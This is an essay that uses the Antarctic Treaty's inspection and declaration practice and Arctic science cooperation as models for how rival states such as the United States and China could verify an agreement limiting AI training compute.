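# Polar inspection and science agreements as models for verifying AI agreements between rival states

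## The polar agreements and the problem of checking AI limits

In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, reserved the land and ice around the South Pole for peaceful use and let one another's officials inspect what they built there. The Arctic has no such treaty, but governments and scientists have worked together there since 1990 through looser arrangements: a scientists' organisation, an intergovernmental forum and, since 2018, a binding agreement on access for research. At both poles, the members included states that were adversaries or later became so. Their experience is relevant to how two rivals such as the United States and China could check an agreement about artificial intelligence.

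If the two governments agreed to limit AI development, or to study its dangers together, each would need to judge whether the other was keeping the agreement. This process is called verification. Monitoring is the part of it that gathers facts, through inspectors' visits, satellite pictures, instruments and the other side's own declarations. Each government would then have to decide what the facts mean, and whether a discrepancy is a violation or a clerical mistake. An inspector can see every room in a building and still not know what the building is for, so good monitoring does not guarantee good verification.

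Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in operations or chips. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, often over weeks or months on thousands of chips. An agreement might, for example, cap the compute used in any single training run.

Such a cap would need checking because a state that kept training while its rival stopped might gain a lead that the rival could never make up, and each government knows that the other has noticed this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of methods written with the United States and China in mind, assumes an opponent that spends billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A breach would also be hard to see from outside, because a training run involves no troop movements and produces no seismic signal. It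 takes place inside a building, on chips that can also do permitted work, and its product is a file. Even a government that fully meant to comply would want evidence about its rival before it held its own companies back. The survey sets the modest, practical standard that checks should "make it difficult to lie without getting caught."

Few writers have connected the polar agreements to this problem, though the link to arms control is better established. Press and McGee argue in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that the Antarctic precedent opened the way for inspection under later treaties on outer space, intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons. Applying the agreements to AI relies mostly on inference from the treaty texts and the practice under them, and the strength of that inference depends on how closely a data centre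 resembles a polar station.

### The Antarctic Treaty and its protocol

Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in Washington on 1 December 1959: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All twelve had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of coordinated science in 1957 and 1958. The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961, when Argentina, Australia and Chile submitted the last ratifications. It applies to everything south of 60° south latitude, including ice shelves, but does not affect states' rights on the high seas there.

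Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits military measures such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but permits military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. A navy ship may therefore supply a research station. Whether equipment is allowed depends on how people use it, and much of it is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. An inspector who finds a satellite dish has learned very little until she knows what it is receiving and for whom. Article V is simpler to apply because it bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, whatever the purpose.

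Article IV deals with who owns Antarctica. Seven of the twelve signatories had already claimed parts of it, and some of the claims overlapped. *Antarctic Treaty*, an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the United States and Russia claim nothing but maintain that they could. The treaty freezes these positions without settling them. No state gives up a claim or has to recognise anybody else's, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force counts for or against a claim.

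Article III requires the parties to exchange plans for their scientific programmes, exchange scientists between expeditions and stations, and make their observations and results freely available, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". This leaves each government considerable room to decide what is practicable.

Article VII sets out two checks. The first is a right of inspection. A state that holds the right appoints observers from among its own nationals and sends their names to the other states that hold it. The observers have complete freedom of access, at any time, to any area of Antarctica. All stations, installations and equipment must be open to them, as must ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people. The article does not list ships that are merely passing through. The same states may observe any area from the air at any time. Under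 Article VIII, only an observer's own country has jurisdiction over what the observer does on the job, so the state under inspection cannot prosecute. This is party-on-party inspection, in which officials of one member state examine the facilities of another. The 1959 text does not provide for institutional inspection, which is carried out by the staff of an international body.

The second part is advance notice. Each party must tell the others beforehand about its expeditions, the stations its nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring in. Governments now file these notices through the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), which the treaty's secretariat runs. Inspectors from another state can then check on site whether the notices are accurate. Press and McGee call the result "mutual assurance" and attribute it to the exchange of information under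 Article III as well as to Article VII.

By 2026 the treaty had 58 member states (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*), but only the 29 Consultative Parties, which make the decisions, may send inspectors. They are the original twelve members and later members that qualified by doing substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by building a station or sending an expedition. China, India and Ukraine are among them. The remaining members must open their stations to inspection but cannot inspect anyone else's. In January 2020, for example, observers from the Australian Antarctic Program inspected Belarus's Mountain Evening Station, but Belarus had no right to inspect an Australian station in return.

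The Consultative Parties meet every year behind closed doors and decide by consensus, so each of the 29 has a veto. At the meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China and Russia blocked the proposal, as Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reported. Applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye to become Consultative Parties also failed for lack of consensus. Yet the same meeting welcomed a report on inspections that the United States had carried out that January at sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). China and Russia could not have vetoed those visits, because Article IX allows states to use their treaty rights whether or not a meeting has agreed measures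 to facilitate them. Keeping inspections separate from consensus decisions would also be useful in an AI agreement, because a body that had to approve each inspection by consensus would let the suspected state block it.

The treaty provides few ways to respond if an inspection finds a violation. A small secretariat in Buenos Aires has supported the meetings and passed on information since 2004, but no administrative body oversees how states carry out their obligations. States in a dispute must consult and try to settle it peacefully, and a case can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. But the treaty is hard to leave. It has no expiry date, and it provides for withdrawal only when an amendment has failed to enter into force or a state has failed to ratify one.

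The parties added the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which took effect in 1998. It designates the continent a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science", prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, and requires states to assess the environmental effects of their planned activities in advance. The protocol also makes inspection a duty as well as a right, since the Consultative Parties "shall arrange" for inspections, individually or together. The consultative meeting may appoint its own observers, which is a step towards institutional inspection. Observers may read the records that the protocol requires a station to keep, whereas the 1959 treaty opened only places and equipment to them. Their report goes first to the inspected state for comment, then to all the parties and the annual meeting, and finally to the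 public. Each party must also publish an annual report on the steps it has taken to comply.

The protocol also provides a firmer way to settle disputes on some subjects. A state that does not choose a forum counts as having accepted arbitration for disputes about the mining ban, environmental assessments and emergency response. Disputes about the ban on military use still fall under the 1959 arrangement, which lets a government refuse to have a judge decide.

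### The Arctic bodies

The Arctic is an ocean surrounded by states. Eight countries have territory there, more than four million people live in the region, and national law governs the land. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how Russia has remilitarised its part of the region, the Western Arctic countries have built up their own military presence, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. No Arctic state has given the others a general right to enter its installations. The region is therefore a model for continuing scientific cooperation between rivals, but not for inspection.

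Unlike Antarctica, however, it resembles the AI case in that facilities stand on undisputed national territory, under national law. This is true of a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia and of a radar station in Murmansk. An observer in Antarctica enters a station on land whose ownership the treaty has set aside. This difference limits how far Article VII can serve as a model for AI agreements, because states granted access to a place where most of them had little to hide and none had an agreed title.

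The Arctic Council is the broadest of the Arctic bodies. Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded it in Ottawa on 19 September 1996 by signing the *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (1996). Six organisations of Indigenous peoples, including the Saami Council and the Inuit Circumpolar Council, sit with the governments as Permanent Participants. They have full consultation rights, but only the eight states make decisions, by consensus. The founders limited the Council to common Arctic concerns, especially the environment and sustainable development, and excluded military security from its mandate. The Council says that it has no programme budget, so one or more states must sponsor every project, and that it cannot enforce its guidelines or recommendations.

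Most of the Council's work happens in six working groups, which are standing groups of scientific and technical experts. One monitors pollution and climate change, and another promotes action to reduce contaminants. The other four deal with plants and animals, emergencies, the marine environment, and the health and livelihoods of the region's people. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members suspended their participation, and cooperation has only partly recovered. Russia remained a member throughout, and under the consensus rule the other seven could not have expelled it without its agreement.

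The International Arctic Science Committee (IASC) is older and less closely tied to governments. National scientific organisations from the same eight countries founded it in August 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed. Each country belongs through a single scientific body, which represents its Arctic researchers and appoints its representative. A country that wants to join must show published research in at least two major fields over at least five years, a test similar to the one for becoming a Consultative Party in Antarctica. IASC now has 25 member countries, including Russia, the United States and China. China is not one of the eight members of the Arctic Council, so only IASC has both the United States and China as full members. Its scientific work is organised into five specialist groups, on the atmosphere, the frozen regions, the sea, the land and human society, with up to two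 scientists from each country in every group. The IASC (2026) handbook also lists an advisory body for international research in the Russian Arctic. A committee of this kind can plan and coordinate research, but it has no power to open a border or make a ministry release its data.

The eight Arctic governments signed the *Agreement on Enhancing International Arctic Scientific Cooperation* in Fairbanks, Alaska, on 11 May 2017, with Rex Tillerson signing for the United States and Sergey Lavrov for Russia. It entered into force on 23 May 2018, according to the US Arctic Research Commission's *A legally binding Arctic Scientific Cooperation Agreement*. The agreement is binding, but its obligations are soft. Governments must use their "best efforts" to ease the entry and exit of researchers, equipment, samples and data, and to give access to civilian research facilities. They must also facilitate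 access to the areas each has listed in an annex (Russia lists its areas by district). They support full and open access to metadata, the descriptions of what data exist, but only "encourage" open access to the data themselves. All these commitments are subject to each country's laws and available money. Governments resolve disputes by direct negotiation, and any of them can withdraw on six months' notice.

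A Norwegian permafrost researcher who wants to drill near Norilsk has to apply to the Russian authorities, who must decide promptly but may refuse her under Russian law. If they let her in, she is there to study the ground. An Antarctic observer needs no such permission and is there to inspect the station itself.

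## Getting rivals to accept inspection

In 1959 the Soviet Union gave American officials the right to enter any of its Antarctic stations at any time. It resisted foreign inspectors almost everywhere else, and in 1963 the two governments could not agree on how many inspections a year a ban on nuclear tests would need. Anyone who wants to use Antarctica as a model for AI has to explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection there.

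For a decade, the United States tried to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctic diplomacy. Marie Jacobsson describes the failed plans in a chapter of Berkman, Lang and colleagues' *Science Diplomacy* (2011). In 1948 the State Department proposed that eight friendly states govern the continent together, partly to exclude the Soviet Union. Most of the states with territorial claims disliked the idea, and in June 1950 the Soviet government announced that it would not recognise any Antarctic regime set up without it. President Eisenhower changed course in 1958. According to Muntean's *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (2025), his reasoning was that Soviet expeditions were already on the continent and would stay even if a treaty excluded their government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings, but Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to treaty talks that May. Diplomats from twelve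 countries then held sixty confidential meetings before the formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959.

Inspection was one of the easier subjects to negotiate. On 28 April 1959 Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, and the Soviet diplomat Yuri Filippov agreed that they might drop any limit on the number of observers. Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and told him that he did not at that time foresee major difficulties with the inspection article. Daniels recorded this in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). After two more meetings that week, he concluded that the governments still disagreed only on which other countries could join and how to settle disputes, as the Soviet Union was less willing to accept foreign judges than foreign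 inspectors.

### Why the Soviet government agreed

Much of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from American intelligence estimates and American diplomats' notes on what Soviet officials told them. These sources are weaker evidence than records of Soviet officials' own discussions would be.

Antarctica had little military value. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), an estimate prepared with the State Department and the armed services, found no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible military use of scientific data. Its analysts thought it possible but unlikely that the Soviet Union would want the continent for missile tests, submarine and aircraft bases or military communications, though they saw some potential value in tracking satellites from there. No Soviet official confirmed this American inference, but Soviet conduct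 in the negotiation fits it.

Inspection also threatened to expose little, because no government had spent years building secret installations in Antarctica that it would now have to open or dismantle. Soviet exploration had begun only in late 1955, and by February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases there, with a sixth planned. This made inspection easier for Moscow to accept, though that is again an inference. The United States did have some secrets to protect. In 1961 the US Navy asked what its crews should do about classified papers on ships that foreign observers might board. It had already restricted the code equipment on those ships to items that a foreigner could look at without doing lasting damage. Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica*, proposed letting observers examine papers only far enough to establish that they were papers. So the government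 that had pressed hardest for "complete freedom of access" still saw a limit to it. The limit did little harm in Antarctica, where observers were looking for weapons and fortifications, but it would matter much more in a data centre, where the regulated product is itself a file.

Article IV removed another obstacle to inspection by freezing territorial claims. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported in October 1959 that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land that Australia claimed. Without the freeze, an Australian official who demanded entry might have seemed to be asserting ownership, and a Soviet station chief who agreed might have seemed to accept the claim. The idea came from Julio Escudero, a Chilean professor who had suggested a temporary freeze in 1948.

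Both superpowers' positions on ownership are well documented. The Soviet government refused in diplomatic notes of 1939 and 1950 to recognise any state's claim. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* (1959) that when France proposed a draft without the protection for states that did not recognise claims, his delegation replied that this protection was essential. The evidence linking the freeze to Soviet acceptance of inspectors is less direct. The link is a fairly safe inference from how the two articles fit together.

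Each side also feared what the other might do later. Beck's *Fifty years on* (2009) calls this Antarctica's "negative strategic utility", because governments cared less about putting forces there than about denying the advantage to the other bloc. *The New York Times* warned in October 1959 that Soviet launching pads on the continent could be used to blackmail the whole southern hemisphere. Beck also cites Soviet complaints about the threat from "western imperialists". He quotes John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office and thought that the parties gained little from the treaty but would have lost a good deal without it. Beck and Heap were judging in hindsight, and Heap's judgement covers all twelve governments. Their views still help explain why rivals accepted inspection, because a state that mainly wants to know that its rival has not built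 a base can learn this by visiting.

The International Geophysical Year had given the two sides' scientists and officials practice in working together. At a planning conference in Paris in 1955, the French chairman, Georges Laclavère, ruled politics out of order, and the participants resolved that their aims were exclusively scientific. The Soviet delegate to the treaty conference, Vasili Kuznetsov, later spoke of "favourable conditions" for the agreement. In Beck's account, these were above all the cooperation during the Geophysical Year and better East–West relations, including progress in the nuclear talks at Geneva and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Kuznetsov's remark is the closest thing to a Soviet explanation, but it was a diplomat's public statement. The CIA had predicted in 1958 that Moscow would base its decision on wider East–West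 considerations, not on the merits of Antarctica alone. Beck points out that the timing was also lucky, because about five months after the signing the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

The best-documented Soviet aim was to be included in decisions about Antarctica. The Soviet government had demanded this in its 1950 statement, and the CIA expected it to accept nothing less than equal status and unhampered access. The treaty gave it both. In return, the Soviet Union had to accept terms that included inspection of its stations, though its officials gained the same right to enter American stations.

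Once the Soviet delegates had accepted inspection, they used it to argue for a complete ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica. In early November 1959 Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger reported to Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviet delegation wanted a flat prohibition and objected that the exception would complicate inspection. An observer who found signs of a blast would also have had to establish its purpose. The flat prohibition became Article V of the Antarctic Treaty.

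### Why the United States insisted on inspecting alone

*Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, attached to the American delegation's October 1959 instructions for the conference, made an effective right of inspection "by the U.S." a requirement for signing. A right held collectively by the parties would not have been enough.

*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes this to the Korean War, when the United States had trouble conducting inspections with several other countries. A former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020 wrote the analysis, but it cites no document for the claim. The claim probably refers to the commission of neutral states that the 1953 armistice created to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. One side chose Sweden and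 Switzerland as members and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, so the commission could split evenly on any important question.

The Antarctic Treaty does not require joint inspections or provide for neutral teams, because a mixed team has to agree on where to go, what to look at and what it saw, while a national team needs only an order from its own government. States may still inspect together, and many have.

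Besides security in Antarctica, the United States wanted the article to make later agreements with the Soviet Union easier to reach, according to CSIS. Those agreements would cover nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament, all subjects on which Moscow had so far refused terms. Phleger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that inspection would protect the parties against violations and also be "a valuable source of practical experience" of international inspection. The parties could gain that experience in Antarctica, where mistakes would do little harm.

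The Senate approved the Antarctic Treaty by 66 votes to 21. Muntean records that opponents doubted the Soviet Union could be trusted to keep it, even though the treaty gave American inspectors unlimited access and required the United States to give up almost nothing. An AI agreement that opened American laboratories to Chinese inspectors would be much harder to get through the Senate.

### Three inspections or seven

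The first real test of Phleger's hope soon came in negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The governments needed inspections because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But every inspection was also an opportunity for espionage, and the inspections would have taken place inside the Soviet Union, not on a remote ice sheet. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode as a warning for people who design limits on AI.

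Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how people used real technical uncertainty in political arguments. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity weakens the seismic signal, but how far a cheat could rely on this depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would be easy and concluded that no ban could be verified. Supporters stressed how hard the method was to carry out and the consequences of being caught.

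Besides the number of inspections, the governments disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They eventually left out underground tests, the part that needed inspectors. The treaty they signed later that year covers explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For these they could largely rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence used to check a rival without entering its territory.

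In the Antarctic talks, by contrast, two diplomats had agreed in one conversation that a limit on observers might be dropped. A limit matters only when each visit harms the host in some way. The number of inspections is therefore a poor starting point for negotiations. If the two sides are fighting over it, they have probably not settled what an inspector may see or what happens when the evidence is ambiguous, and they are using the number to protect themselves in case those questions are settled against them.

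### How far the precedent travelled

Maurel (2023) argues in *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes* that the Antarctic negotiators revived a form of inspection that states had largely forgotten since the peace treaties of 1919. Later drafters copied only part of it.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the closest parallel to the Antarctic Treaty. It opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to the other parties on a reciprocal basis, but visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take safety precautions. Antarctic observers have no such duty. The treaty also forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but gives no right to inspect objects there. In 1967 both superpowers already had military satellites in orbit, and they accepted inspection only on the Moon and other celestial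 bodies, where there were no stations to visit.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. States may observe one another's activities there without interfering, and must consult if doubts remain, but entering an installation would require a further agreement. The United States had insisted on inspecting everything in Antarctica, but it was more cautious about the seabed, where it had something to lose. It resisted a Soviet proposal to ban all military uses, partly because it relied on seabed equipment to track submarines.

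Latin American governments chose a different method of inspection for the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from their region. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966) describes the two models then available: national teams in Antarctica, and teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material and plants to military use. In Mexico City in 1965, the Tlatelolco drafters proposed that members adopt the IAEA's whole safeguards system, and the final treaty included this proposal.

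In one respect this is a better precedent for AI than Antarctica, because it covers working, dual-use facilities on national territory. But its members were not nuclear-armed rivals, and the agency's inspectors could track a physical substance by weighing and counting it.

The other treaties on Press and McGee's list, on intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons, did let foreign inspectors into important sites. But they came decades later and replaced open access with detailed rules. The missile treaty of 1987, for instance, listed the sites that inspectors could visit and set yearly quotas, the kind of arrangement that the negotiators of 1963 had failed to agree on. Rivals have thus accepted inspection of important sites, but never with the open access allowed in Antarctica.

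### Was anything at stake?

All this supports a serious objection to using Antarctica as a model. States opened their stations to inspection because the stations did not matter strategically. When the same governments turned to nuclear tests, orbit and the seabed, where they had programmes to protect, they limited the inspections, narrowed the ban or did without inspection. On this view, the treaty shows only that rivals will let each other verify the absence of something neither wants. It offers no guidance for a technology that both want badly, and its long success owes more to Antarctica's unimportance than to the inspection rights in Article VII.

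A defender of the precedent can answer that Antarctica was quiet partly because governments acted in time. Berkman and colleagues include Jacobsson's point that Argentina, Britain, Chile and the United States had all sent military expeditions there earlier, between 1943 and 1948, and Beck mentions an Anglo-Argentine clash at Hope Bay in 1952. Once a superpower had built a missile-tracking station or an airbase there, it would have had secrets to guard and a military service arguing to keep them. The negotiators agreed on inspection in 1959, before any such base existed, and that agreement may be the reason nothing was at stake in 1970, if that was the case.

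The reply is sound but incomplete. Nobody can show that either superpower would have militarised Antarctica without the treaty, and the CIA thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to. The record does support the claim that inspection of an activity is much easier to agree on before anyone depends on that activity. It does not show that open access would have survived if the activity had later become valuable, because that has not been seriously tested in Antarctica.

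The Antarctic bargain was stable because neither side expected to gain much by breaking it. AI rivals also fear each other, but they hope to win as well. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors check it. He argues that such a deal makes sense if both governments value early warning and neither believes that a small lead will last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

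### What to settle first

The American position paper of 1959 is a useful guide to setting priorities in negotiations because it separated what the U.S. Department of State required from what it merely wanted. The United States would sign the Antarctic Treaty only if it included peaceful use, the right of inspection and a freeze on territorial claims, and only if the Soviet Union and all seven claimant states took part. The department strongly supported compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice but was willing to give it up if necessary. The final treaty included inspection but not compulsory jurisdiction.

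Negotiators of an AI agreement should first choose an activity that both governments could do without, and define it so clearly that inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. They should then make the right to inspect that activity a condition of signing, and include a clause stating what a government does not concede by granting access. Even on undisputed territory, either government might fear that opening one data centre would create a claim to enter others. Negotiators can leave the number of visits until technical teams have tested what a visit reveals. These recommendations are inferences from the Antarctic and test-ban records, and the last is also supported by Daley's proposal for joint testing before treaty positions harden. He points to a group of scientific experts that spent two decades developing and testing methods later used for the comprehensive test-ban treaty,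 and warns that there will not be that much time for AI.

AI as a whole is no longer an activity of this kind, because companies sell it, armed forces use it, and both governments count it as a source of national power. The best remaining candidate is a training run much larger than any that either country has carried out. A limit on runs of that size would not require anyone to stop a current project, and governments could agree that any new data centre able to support one would be open to inspection from the day it was built.

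Even this differs from the Antarctic case. States could agree on the rule before anyone had carried out a forbidden run, but to confirm that nobody was doing so, inspectors would also need some view of the large data centres that already exist, which are full of secrets. The opportunity might also be short. Three years passed between Eisenhower's invitation and the treaty's entry into force, and in that time no one built a missile base in Antarctica. Over three years of AI development, a limit that began well above current practice could easily end up below it.

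## Declaring activities and inspecting stations

The Antarctic Treaty grants the right of inspection in a few sentences and leaves governments to work out how to use it. Governments first declare their activities, and inspectors later compare the declarations with what they find at the stations. Inspectors have little else to compare their findings with, and without inspections other governments would have to take the declarations on trust. The parties have carried out inspections since the 1960s, though never many, and in recent years they have neglected the declarations.

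### Advance notice

Article VII requires a government to give advance notice of expeditions by its own ships and nationals, and of every other expedition organised in its territory or leaving from it. If a German company organises a cruise that sails from an Argentine port, both governments must report the voyage, and a third government can compare the two reports.

For many years, governments sent each other this information in diplomatic notes, a method that CSIS calls inefficient. In 2012 they agreed to use the online EIES instead, and to report some things the treaty does not mention, such as research rockets. Inspectors can also use the shared database to look up a station before they visit it.

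It also makes missing reports easy to count. By the 2023 consultative meeting, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report for each of the previous ten years, and the number of parties that filed had dropped by 20 per cent over the same period. Even governments that filed usually left out some topics, including compulsory ones. William Muntean, who wrote the CSIS analysis, was the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica from 2018 to 2023. He wants stricter reporting and more inspections, but a count of missing reports leaves little room for his views to affect the result.

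China is the most important state with a long gap in its reporting. It filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, then submitted reports for the two most recent seasons. It began building its fifth station, now called Qinling, in 2017, so other governments could not follow the project through the EIES for most of the construction period. CSIS argues that such gaps call China's motives and capabilities into question. China did not hide the station itself, however, and American and Australian inspectors both visited it in early 2020.

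A bigger problem is that almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment, according to the secretariat, although the treaty requires it. Article I lets armed forces work in Antarctica for peaceful purposes, and advance notice is supposed to let other states tell a naval doctor at a research station from an officer whose presence nobody has explained. Because nearly every government leaves the entry blank, other states can't tell whether a blank means that a station has no soldiers or that nobody filled in the form. A government could therefore hide a military presence by leaving the entry blank, and the omission would not stand out.

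The most likely reason for the decline is that filing takes work every season and a government that skips it faces no consequences. CSIS proposes that the secretariat or another neutral body report every year on who has filed, and that the United States set an example by filing complete reports on time.

The parties addressed the problem in Hiroshima in May 2026 with a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to share through the EIES what the treaty and the protocol already oblige them to share, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Resolutions of the consultative meeting have no legal force, and the ministry mentioned no deadline or penalty. Governments have neglected this obligation for a decade, so urging them to meet it will probably change little unless someone also publishes the names of those that still do not file. An AI agreement could take a simple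 precaution by requiring parties to write "none" when they have nothing to declare, so that leaving a field empty is itself a breach. No author has proposed this for AI agreements.

### Preparing and carrying out an inspection

The fullest account of how governments inspect is the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States ran the group and put questions to the parties. Nine governments and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an environmental group, replied. China and Russia did not reply, so the report mostly reflects the views of governments that are comfortable with inspection.

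When an inspecting government circulates the names of its observers, it does not have to say where they are going or when. Other governments learn that an inspection is coming, but because Antarctica is larger than Europe, this gives any one station little warning.

The inspecting state then chooses which sites to visit. The contact group had a list of stations that nobody had inspected, at least since the environmental protocol took effect in 1998, and asked whether these should come first. Germany, Spain and South Africa wanted every Consultative Party to receive the list. France replied that the lack of an earlier inspection could not be the only or the first criterion. Australia preferred to spend limited resources on major facilities, which carry more environmental risk, because some of the uninspected sites were small and open only in summer. Australia's approach is sensible for checking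 fuel tanks and sewage but less convincing for checking military use, because a government could hide military activity at the stations inspectors never visit.

Most respondents also wanted inspectors to look at tourism, which inspectors can already do. In 2006 an American team visited three cruise ships as well as stations such as Russia's Bellingshausen and China's Great Wall, according to the report by the State Department's Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs. Australia objected that inspection exists mainly to check governments and that tour operators can be supervised in other ways.

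The treaty does not require inspectors to warn a station. Press and McGee write that in practice most stations do get advance notice, because of concern for the inspectors' safety. Australia told the contact group that calling ahead can establish whether a visit would be safe, avoid a clash with other work and secure local transport from the host. The United States and ASOC insisted that inspectors keep the option of arriving without notice. South Africa worried that inspectors may be unable to warn stations with poor communications, and may arrive to find that the people or information they need are not available.

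How much advance notice weakens an inspection depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Station staff cannot remove a runway or a fuel depot in a day or two, but they can hide papers or a small instrument.

A government must also decide whether to inspect alone or with others. Each Consultative Party may inspect alone, and the United States told the contact group that the annual meeting should not favour either method. The strongest reason to inspect jointly is cost. France pointed out that ships, aircraft and other logistics cost much more than the inspectors' flights, and a state without its own polar transport may be unable to inspect any other way. Joint teams also bring more languages and skills, and South Africa thought that they made inspections more objective. But Australia found joint inspections harder to plan, and the United States noted that consulting possible partners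 early makes it harder to keep an inspection a surprise. Germany suggested limiting joint inspections to three countries. Argentina wanted each country to supply a fair share of the team, so that one country would not run the inspection with only token participation from the others.

Britain's record suggests that joint inspection can be thorough. By CSIS's count, Britain has taken part in seven joint inspections and has visited 138 sites in all, far more than any other country. In 2005, for example, British, Peruvian and Australian inspectors travelled together on the Royal Navy icebreaker *Endurance*, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

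The 1991 protocol lets the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting appoint its own inspection team, an alternative the parties have not tried. France reminded the meeting's contact group of this in 2017 and suggested that such a team might be good at picking the right targets. Parties therefore still inspect one another, even when several share a ship to do it.

Respondents were reluctant to prescribe an ideal team, but several described similar ones, made up of an environmental expert, an operations manager, a scientist, and a lawyer or policy official. They also wanted people who could judge the state of fuel tanks and sewage systems, give first aid, take photographs and assess historic huts. Germany thought that a small team should be free to cover only part of what inspections usually cover. Nobody asked for expertise in military electronics or satellite communications, which an inspector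 would need to recognise dual-use equipment. This omission fits a change in the purpose of inspections. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections* explains that the right to inspect began as a safeguard against Cold War suspicion and now also serves environmental stewardship.

France and the United States wanted at least one inspector to speak the language of the station's staff, while South Africa would accept a translator. Inspectors who cannot read the labels or talk to the mechanic have to rely on whichever of their hosts speaks English.

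Inspectors usually carry a checklist. In 1993 a British, Italian and South Korean team used an early set, which is preserved in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Checklists Used by the United Kingdom/Italy/South Korea Antarctic Treaty Joint Inspection Team* (1994). The parties agreed on the version that the contact group discussed in 2010. It is optional, and several governments stressed that it must not restrict what an inspector may look at. France noticed that some of its questions, such as those on telecommunications and medical facilities, go beyond what the protocol requires.

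Argentina and France fill in the inspection checklist for their own stations before inspectors arrive. Argentina argued that this leaves less paperwork during the visit and more time to look around, which matters when the weather may cut the visit short. Norway was wary of completing the checklist from documents because it considered what inspectors find on location the most interesting part. The two approaches are compatible if inspectors treat the completed checklist as another declaration to test. The risk is that a tired team will copy the host's answers into its own report.

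Britain thought that observers inside a station should follow its health and safety rules unless the rules hindered the inspection, for example by limiting where observers could go. ASOC suggested using body cameras and drones where these would not interfere with the station's work. Argentina warned that such short inspections are very unlikely to detect damage that builds up over years, and that detecting it would take long-term monitoring.

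The inspecting government then writes a report, and the parties discuss it at their annual meeting. As Argentina emphasised, the report's recommendations are the opinion of the state that wrote it and are not binding. The discussions are closed, but the public can now read about them sooner. The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting appeared less than a month after it ended, possibly faster than ever before, according to Walters.

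### Inspections from 1963 to 2026

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations McMurdo and South Pole. The United States followed in 1964, inspecting several stations, two of them Soviet. Whether or not anyone planned it, this order helped, because the United States had insisted on inspection and was the first to undergo it, by a friendly state. When Americans later inspected the Soviet stations, they asked for no more access than American stations had already given.

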